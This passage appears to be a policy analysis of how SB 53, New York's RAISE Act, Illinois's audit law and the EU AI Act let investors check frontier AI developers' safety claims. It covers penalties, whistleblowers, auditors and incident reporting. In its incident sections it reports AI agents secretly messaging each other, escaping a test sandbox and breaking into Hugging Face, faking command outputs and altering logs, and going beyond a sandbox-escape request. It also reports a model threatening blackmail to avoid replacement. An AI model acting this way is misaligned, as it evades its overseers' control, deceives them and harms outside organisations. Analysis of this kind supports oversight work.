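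Anthropic therefore took in revenue equal to SB 53's maximum penalty about every 12 minutes. The RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or about 12 and 36 minutes of revenue. The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. Ten false sentences in one system card might count as one violation or ten, but even ten would cost only about two hours' revenue.

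Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its $33.2 billion turnover for nine months alone would be $996 million, nearly a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation.

Suppose a false claim would let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $100 million, with a one in ten chance of exposure. The expected penalty under SB 53 is at most $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million), a thousandth of the gain. With the maximum European fine of $996 million, the expected penalty would be $99.6 million, almost as much as the gain. However, the Commission might well fine less than the maximum, and companies rarely know their chance of exposure.

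A developer that lies risks more than the American penalties. If a court found that it had misled people about a bioweapons test, it would lose customers and might also face claims under securities law. Investors can't sue for the penalties in California or New York, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois's Act also bars private lawsuits. So the deterrent depends largely on whether a few public officials choose to enforce the laws.

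### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 had an early test in February 2026, within six weeks of taking effect. A watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

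OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

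The dispute shows that outsiders can check a company's published documents against each other, but not against the model. The framework and the safety report were both public, so a small organisation could compare them and find an apparent contradiction within days of the release. That supports the disclosure view. But nobody outside OpenAI could settle whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive test and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project could only point out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

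In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed two of these critics, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, for their communications about SB 53 and other matters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk and wanted to uncover ties to competitors. Whatever the motive, people who volunteer to check a company's claims may face legal bills that investors won't cover.

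Nolan reported that California's Attorney General would not say whether he was investigating. An investor reading about the complaint that week couldn't tell whether officials took it seriously.

### California's lawsuit and the older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over other conduct. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from an OpenAI test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, including by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models.

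The second claim shows that a state can sue over false safety statements without using SB 53's penalties. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. The Unfair Competition Law offers remedies that SB 53's penalty clause lacks. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and hand over any profits from them.

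The state seeks a fine of $2,500 for each violation, so it would have to prove 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. But the total could be very large if the court counted one violation for every person a statement misled.

OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than it had published or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This figure may be the most valuable information for investors to come out of the case so far. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, an official obtained the figure by asking questions, and no reader could have worked it out from OpenAI's documents.

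California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of "a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks", according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state's complaint says OpenAI responded with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If that is true, shareholders who write to the company have little hope of learning more than the state did.

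OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July, but the outside inquiry into the breach was limited. No court has ruled on the allegations.

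Other states have also turned to general laws. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for fraudulent misrepresentation and under its consumer-protection statute, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In August, a group of attorneys general told Altman in a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026) that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. These laws cover everyday harms that SB 53 leaves out, so investors who look only for enforcement of the AI statutes will miss much of the legal risk.

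The European Commission sent information requests in August 2026, the same month its enforcement powers took effect. Article 101 lets it fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. But officials must keep the companies' confidential information secret, so an investor may learn about a false answer only if the Commission announces a fine.

### What employees can reveal

An employee who helped run a test knows whether the published account is true. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, so its whistleblower protection covers safety staff who have reasonable cause to report one to officials or to a manager with authority over the matter. A developer may not forbid such reports by contract or punish employees for making them.

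An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that their report contributed to the developer's action. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons, which is a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. A court can also order the developer to pay a winning employee's legal fees, and can issue a temporary order while the case continues.

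Whistleblowers are most useful against lies that many people know about. If 50 employees know that a claim is false and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If only five know, the chance is about 10%. Companies may therefore be more truthful about a test that involved a whole department than about a decision three executives made.

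SB 53 protects only some of those people. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's coverage, and the people a company hires to attack its models may well be contractors. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct. The law firm summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes Illinois's rules as stronger than California's, but two of the features it lists, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, are also in SB 53.

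None of this sends information to investors. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who tells a shareholder or a journalist, and reports to the Attorney General stay confidential. Investors benefit if the possibility of a report deters the company from making false claims, or if the state sues. NPR reports that California has accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, so the state doubts that the possibility of a report is deterring companies as it should.

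### Illinois and the audits other states dropped

Audits could check a developer's claims without an employee having to take the risk of speaking up. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have begun in 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. New York's legislators also dropped one from the RAISE Act. As a result, neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework, as the law firm Akerman observed.

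Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires every large frontier developer to undergo an independent audit each year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer hires the auditor but must follow rules on the auditor's independence, including limits on financial ties, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes. The Act also has rules on the auditor's competence and on publishing the audit report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so investors should be able to read at least some version of it.

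The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift towards making companies show that their safety processes are "actually operating as intended". That would be an improvement. For example, if a company promises in its framework that a named committee will review every model before release, an auditor can ask for the minutes of each meeting.

But the auditor checks whether a company meets the Act's framework requirements, not whether its models are safe. In its legal framework, OpenAI says it "may" ask outside experts for input. If it never asked anyone, an auditor would still have to conclude that it had kept this promise. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass every year, while one with a strict framework could fail over a missed deadline. An investor would need to read the framework alongside the audit to know what passing meant.

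Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Software could then find every figure that changed between two reports, but it couldn't check whether the figures were true.

### California's voluntary auditors

California's two laws of September 2026 prepare for AI audits but do not require them. SB 813 creates a voluntary system, under the state's Government Operations Agency, for independent verification organisations that assess AI models. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO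 Dive reported.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have given the work to a new state commission. According to the California State Assembly, the commission would have published minimum standards for checking whether a system met the law, and advanced standards for systems that did much better. Having one public body set both would have been useful to investors, who could have asked which companies had met the advanced standards.

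Because audits are voluntary, investors can learn something from which companies commission them. If audits became cheap and common, careful companies would have more reason than careless ones to commission one, so a refusal would look suspicious. Investors can learn little from a refusal now, because a careful company may be waiting for the new auditors to establish themselves.

### Evaluators in Europe

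The EU Code goes further than any American law now in force. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. A company can skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the company searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. The second exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but a company that would rather avoid outside testing could make little effort to find them.

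After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, a record of the model's reasoning. Filters can hide what a model is able to do, so an evaluator who tests only the public version may see many refusals without learning what would happen if someone got past the filter.

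The signatory selects these evaluators using criteria it publishes. It promises not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they meet certain conditions. Investors may therefore be able to read independent findings, though nobody has to publish any.

Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. This is the strongest check in the three regimes, but the Commission uses it for enforcement and has no duty to share its findings with investors.

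### Governor Newsom's proposals

Newsom's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would require independent testing in California. They followed a September order in which he asked state agencies how to require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the frameworks the companies must publish under SB 53, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

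Under California's proposal, independent organisations licensed by the state would turn the state's baseline standards into tests. They would assess developers continually, with enough access to the models to do so, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Testing against the state's standards would avoid the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which tests a company against its own promises. Whether investors could see the results would still depend on what the final law said about publishing them.

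The expert panel behind the recommendations also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's earlier working group and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation.

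Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

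| Check | Who chooses and pays | What the checker may see | What investors can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer, within independence rules | Evidence of compliance with the framework requirements | The auditor's report, under the Act's publication rules |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | What the developer agrees to show | Nothing unless a developer volunteers and someone publishes the result |
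| Outside evaluators under the EU Code | Developer chooses and normally pays; access after release is free | The model, including a version with few safeguards after release | Whatever the evaluators or the company publish |
| Commission evaluation under the AI Act | Commission | The model, and source code if the Commission asks | No duty to publish |
| Newsom's proposals | Developer pays; the state might assign the auditor | Enough of the model to test it against state standards | Not settled; regulators get the full findings |

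### When the company pays its auditor

AI evaluators already feel pressure to please their clients because they have so few. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Nonprofits such as METR can face this pressure too, because an evaluator needs a company's permission to see its models.

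Leniency can make an audit almost useless to investors, who would see the same certificate on the company's website either way. In the earlier example, 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones would pass the audit, so a pass lowered an investor's estimate that a company was careless from 20% to about 8%. If a lenient auditor passed 80% of the careless companies instead, the likelihood ratio would be 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.89, and the estimate would fall only to about 18%.

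Companies can get the same result from strict auditors by shopping around. Suppose a developer may hire three, each with an independent 30% chance of passing a careless company, and publish only the best report. The chance that a careless company gets at least one pass is:

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%

A careful company is almost certain to get at least one pass (1 − 0.1^3, or 99.9%). A published pass now lowers the investor's estimate only to about 14%. Investors would need to know how many audits a company started, as well as the result it published.

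Conflict-of-interest rules like those in Illinois can prevent cruder problems, such as an auditor owning shares in its client. But they don't remove the auditor's interest in earning next year's fee, which creates the pressure Saurous described.

California's panel wants the state to be able to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor isn't independent or competent enough. An auditor that passed a careless client to keep that client's fees would then risk losing its whole business. Giving regulators the unredacted findings would increase that risk, because an official could see a bad test result that the auditor had played down. This only works if the state employs people who can understand the findings.

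Having the state assign auditors, which the panel recommended that California consider, would do more to keep auditors independent. A developer couldn't choose a lenient auditor or punish a strict one by hiring a rival the next year. Developers could still pay for the audits, and the panel expects them to, since it suggests adding a surcharge to the fees to fund public computing. If the state also collected the fees, as New York does when it charges developers for DIGIT's work, developers wouldn't pay auditors directly.

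Having the state assign auditors also has drawbacks. Officials might pick a cheap auditor over a good one, and a company could be slow to cooperate with auditors it hadn't chosen. There may also be too few good auditors. California's abandoned plan gave the profession until 2030 to grow, but Illinois will need its first auditors two years earlier. Until the profession grows, a state that revoked a bad auditor's licence might not find a better replacement.

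## Whether incident reports reach investors in time

An accident can change a company's value within a day, so investors need to hear about it quickly. In 2026 they learned of some serious AI incidents within days and of others only after months. The news came from developers, a victim or journalists. None of it came from officials publishing developers' filings under SB 53 or the EU Code, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

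### The Hugging Face breach, date by date

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July has left the fullest record. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with many of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of help with the test. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

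- 12 May: during a training run, an agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents.
- Late May: an OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- 4 July: the agents' activity knocks out an internal service. The security team repairs it without realising what the agents have been doing, and testing resumes.
- 11 July: agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
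- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in, without naming OpenAI.
- 19 July: a security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible.
- 5 August: at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI reveals that agents had been exchanging messages since May.
- 10 August: California legislators question OpenAI, Anthropic and Cal OES.
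- 26 August: OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish their own.
- 16 November: California's Attorney General sues OpenAI.

OpenAI took nine days from 11 July to discover its role in the breach and one more day to announce it. A reporting law can shorten only the second delay. If all three regimes had covered the breach, the deadlines counted from the discovery on 20 July would have fallen on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California, all after the public announcement on 21 July.

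OpenAI had less choice about disclosure than the dates suggest. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in it, and that would have been risky once the two companies had spoken. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

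The earlier warning signs came out much more slowly, as no victim was pressing OpenAI to disclose them. A team noticed the agents' messages about two weeks after they began, but the public heard about them some ten weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the August report showed that OpenAI had missed several such signs and failed to act on them. An investor judging OpenAI's management would probably care more about these failures than about the break-in.

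The first announcement also needed correcting. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach partly to "an even more capable pre-release model". An investor could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's next product was dangerous and would be late. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the models involved had used accounts on four other services. Prompt reports will often contain errors like this, so investors who act on them risk being misled.

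Even the August reports arrived in time for OpenAI's backers, who had closed one funding round in March and didn't put in more money until November. Shareholders in a listed company would have been worse off. The break-in happened over a weekend, and the stock market was open for six full days before OpenAI's announcement. Anyone buying a listed developer's shares in those six days would have paid too much, although the company itself wouldn't have known about the break-in for most of that time.

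### Why California did not require a report

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow of Cal OES whether the state's SB 53 portal had received any reports. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He didn't say how many reports the portal had received. He had already told legislators that the year's incidents had become known through voluntary disclosure, not a legal duty to report.

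The main reason for his answer is the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but a loss of control meets that definition only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt.

The harm was also far below the Act's catastrophic scale, although the agents' behaviour fitted the Act's description of the danger. They carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Stolen data might count towards the $1 billion threshold for property damage, since property can be intangible according to AGORA's copy of the Act, but OpenAI reported that the agents had obtained only limited private data.

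The remaining category, a model's deception of its own developer, is harder to dismiss. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood's finding that agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those examined, contained false outputs as a result. Agents also tried to alter records of their actions. But the false outputs the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

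The Act makes an exception for deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not attempts to mislead OpenAI, so the exception may not have applied, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. An April incident with Anthropic's Mythos came closer to fitting the exception, because a researcher had asked the model to break out of an isolated system. Mythos did so and then went further than it had been asked to.

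A lawyer could therefore have argued that OpenAI had to report the breach. The argument would depend on whether the agents' conduct showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, but a warning about future models may not meet the Act's standard for reporting.

Snow answered 16 days before METR and Redwood described the false outputs, so Cal OES may not have known about them. A spokesperson later told the news site Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception category didn't apply.

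Officials may also be reading the law too narrowly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but omits the deception category.

The bill appeared broader before legislators narrowed some of the categories. In a 2025 press release, Senator Scott Wiener gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. He told Mission Local he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach.

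### Doubts about compliance

Bauer-Kahan had a more basic worry, telling the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She had just said that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, so she may have meant either that developers were ignoring the law or that it didn't yet apply to them. Snow's answer didn't settle which, because he didn't specify which threshold OpenAI had missed. Bauer-Kahan responded by listing several, including computing power, money and the scale of harm.

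The difference matters to investors because a developer whose breach caused too little harm to count must still publish truthful frameworks and transparency reports, while SB 53 imposes none of those duties for a model that used too little computing power to count. Cal OES's later statement suggests that it meant harm. OpenAI also evidently regards itself as covered, since it has published a framework to comply with the Act.

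OpenAI wasn't ready to classify the incident either. John Lindsay, who works on security there, told the committee he couldn't give "a categorical legal or policy classification" until the investigation was over. He said this six days after a report to Cal OES would have been due, if the Act had required one. Companies may often miss a 15-day deadline if they finish investigating before deciding whether an incident must be reported.

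Bauer-Kahan concluded that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. They were certainly more helpful to investors, who can't read the state's reports. But investors depend on each company's willingness to disclose incidents, and a company that discloses none may have had none, failed to notice them or withheld them.

### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

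Lindsay assured legislators that the investigation was "not a mark your own homework exercise", because outside firms were involved. The security company CrowdStrike helped with the technical response, and METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour. Their report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

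OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and let them talk to its staff. The two groups found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and that 700 joined the attack. They could show in detail how and why the agents came to cooperate.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, though. By agreement, METR and Redwood did not examine:

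- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI investigated it properly;
- whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be enough.

The report deals almost entirely with the week from 7 to 13 July. Mission Local gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but neither period includes the warning signs in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, which continued until 19 July. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the report was good but barely addressed OpenAI's "organizational failures".

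METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that they took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not confirm its claims. But OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits, which they used on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

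Investors can rely on the inquiry for what the agents did in one week of July. Their only sources on what managers knew and when are OpenAI's account and whatever emerges from California's lawsuit.

### Anthropic, Meta and a German website

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs for similar events. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, said at the California hearing that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a contractor had left the connection open. She added that Anthropic had notified the organisations and halted the testing.

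Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which is quick for a search of that size. But it hadn't noticed the break-ins as they happened, and it might never have looked for them without OpenAI's disclosure. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for incidents a company misses because it doesn't check its logs. Guru also disclosed that one of the models wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require it.

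Meta also disclosed an incident. By 10 August, Snow was listing Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose systems had entered real businesses' networks without permission. He gave no dates for Meta's case, so his testimony doesn't show how long its shareholders had waited for the disclosure.

The slowest disclosure came from Reuters rather than a developer. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. The public learned of OpenAI's role more than three months after the event, and after OpenAI had published its long report on Hugging Face.

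Other incidents probably remain unknown. In July, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had disclosed no similar incidents, which didn't prove that none had occurred. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Whether New York or Europe would have caught them

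The RAISE Act would probably have made little difference, even if it had been in force. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but the two states now define incidents in nearly the same way, and the shorter deadline doesn't help if the event isn't reportable.

New York's earlier text, the 2025 bill, would have covered many more incidents, including any that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025). CIO Dive's examples included models acting on their own in ways a user hadn't requested and critical failures of technical controls. Both happened at OpenAI in May. Under the old definition, OpenAI might have had to warn officials by early June, at least five weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

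The EU Code probably did cover the Hugging Face breach, since signatories such as OpenAI must report serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could argue that the Code doesn't apply to a prototype it never meant to sell, but a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and accounted for about 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate.

The hijacking of the German website may have been reportable too, depending on how serious the damage was and when OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI may have told the AI Office about it months before Reuters made it public. Investors can't find out whether it did, because those reports are confidential.

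The table shows how the public learned of each incident and whether the developer had to report it to officials. The RAISE Act column shows whether the developer would have had to report the incident if the final Act had already been in force.

| Incident | Who told the public, and when | Delay | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised messages | OpenAI, 5 August | 85 days from the first message | No clear duty | No clear duty | Doubtful |
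| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 and 10 days from 11 July | No, according to Cal OES; deception arguable | Probably not; deception arguable | Probably |
| German website hijacked in May | Reuters, September | More than three months | No, according to Mission Local | Probably not | Possibly |
| Claude models' three break-ins | Anthropic, 30 July | Found later in old logs | No, according to Mission Local | Probably not | Possibly |
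| Meta's unauthorised access | Meta, by 10 August | Not stated at the hearing | No, according to Mission Local | Probably not | Meta hasn't signed, but must obey the AI Act |

No regime gave investors a right to be told about any of these incidents. KQED contrasted this with California's data-breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose that they have lost people's data. A hacked company may therefore have to tell the public about an attack even if the developer whose model carried it out does not.

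### What an anonymised count can tell an investor

California's first annual incident report will cover incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, without naming companies. It might leave out the Hugging Face breach, because Cal OES decided that the breach wasn't reportable. An investor who read that there had been no critical safety incidents in 2026 could mistakenly conclude that little had gone wrong that year.

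Even a complete count would do little to help investors choose between companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that six equally careful companies have six incidents between them in a year, and that each incident is equally likely to happen at any of them. The probability that a particular company has exactly k incidents is:

P(k) = C(6, k) × (1/6)^k × (5/6)^(6 − k)

Here C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents out of six. The chance that the company has none is (5/6)^6, or about 33%. It has one about 40% of the time, two about 20% of the time, and three or more about 6% of the time. The average is one incident per company, but all six companies have exactly one only about 1.5% of the time.

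The annual report would give the total of six in every case, so shareholders could not tell from it whether their company had no incidents or three.

Naming the companies would help, but investors would have to interpret the reports carefully. If six companies are equally careful, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will have three or more incidents through bad luck alone, and newspapers would probably call that company the most dangerous in the industry.

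Now suppose that investors know one of the six is careless, but not which, and that each incident is three times as likely to happen there as at any particular careful company. Before the report, each company has a one in six chance, or about 17%, of being the careless one. The named report shows that company A had three incidents, three other companies had one each, and two had none. By Bayes' rule, every incident at a company triples the weight an investor should give to the possibility that it is the careless one. Company A gets a weight of 3^3, or 27, the companies with one incident get 3 each, and those with none get 1 each:

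P(A is careless) = 27 ÷ (27 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1) ≈ 71%

The anonymised report would not change the 17% figure, and it would also arrive late. If each report covers a calendar year, an incident in January 2027 would first be counted in January 2028.

A rising total is also hard to interpret. It could mean that models are becoming more dangerous, that companies are testing more, or that they are getting better at noticing failures. An investor in the whole industry might still learn something from an increase from two to forty, but would need to know how much testing companies did each year.

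### The case for narrow, confidential reports

Confidentiality can make companies more willing to look for incidents and report them. Suppose a careful developer has five incidents and finds four, while a careless developer has ten and finds two. If the state published each company's count, the careful developer would look twice as dangerous, and its managers might reasonably decide to search less thoroughly.

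Publicity can discourage companies from reporting incidents, but it can also bring incidents to light. In 2026, Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had publicly disclosed an incident, and it found three break-ins it had missed. If OpenAI had only sent a confidential report to Cal OES, Anthropic might not have known to look. Nobody has measured which effect is larger among AI developers.

Security is a better reason for secrecy, though usually only until someone has fixed the weakness that allowed the break-in. In July, OpenAI announced an incident involving a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but waited a week to name the product. Investors needed to know that the agents had escaped and attacked another company, but not which product was faulty.

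Narrow definitions of reportable incidents save officials from reading about trivial events. In a statement quoted in a California Legislature analysis, supporters of SB 53 praised its reportable incidents as "carefully defined". AI agents misbehave in small ways all the time, and Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI's investigators had billions of agent actions to go through. If every attempt to cheat on a test produced a report, officials could easily miss a serious warning. Investors might also sell a sound company's shares over an event that its engineers considered routine.

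A somewhat wider definition might not cause this problem. Suppose six developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the total that OpenAI has admitted to, and an official spent two days on each report. That would take 960 working days, or between four and five full-time staff. A state that supervises companies worth trillions of dollars could probably afford to hire them.

A law could also require companies to report more to officials while keeping those reports confidential. This would protect candour and security and give the state earlier warning. Investors would gain directly only if officials or companies then published something, as a DIGIT rule could require.

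## Whether securities filings tell investors more

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, a document for investors that it had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of its 335 pages cover "risk factors", which could reduce the value of the shares. The prospectus is often vaguer about the dangers of Anthropic's models than what the company had already published. But it covers what safety problems could cost the business, which the three regimes don't require companies to disclose, and a false statement in it could cost Anthropic far more than one in a framework.

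### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

In its SEC filing, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). That wording doesn't commit the company to any view of how likely such risks are. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi complained that Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

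Investors could already find more exact information about several of the dangers than Anthropic's draft prospectus gives. Wang and Soni (2026), who read the draft, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic warns of behaviour "resembling blackmail". The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that, in tests Anthropic published in May 2025, a model that expected to be replaced threatened to leak an engineer's private information in 84% of runs. In the same tests, the model made participants 2.5 times as successful at planning tasks related to biological weapons. In the prospectus, Anthropic says only that its best models have shown capabilities that could provide "meaningful assistance" to people seeking such weapons.

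Similarly, Anthropic tells investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the figure at more than 80%, according to The Decoder. Wang and Soni found that the draft prospectus didn't disclose what Anthropic spends on safety research, though the company had said in September that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one sample week.

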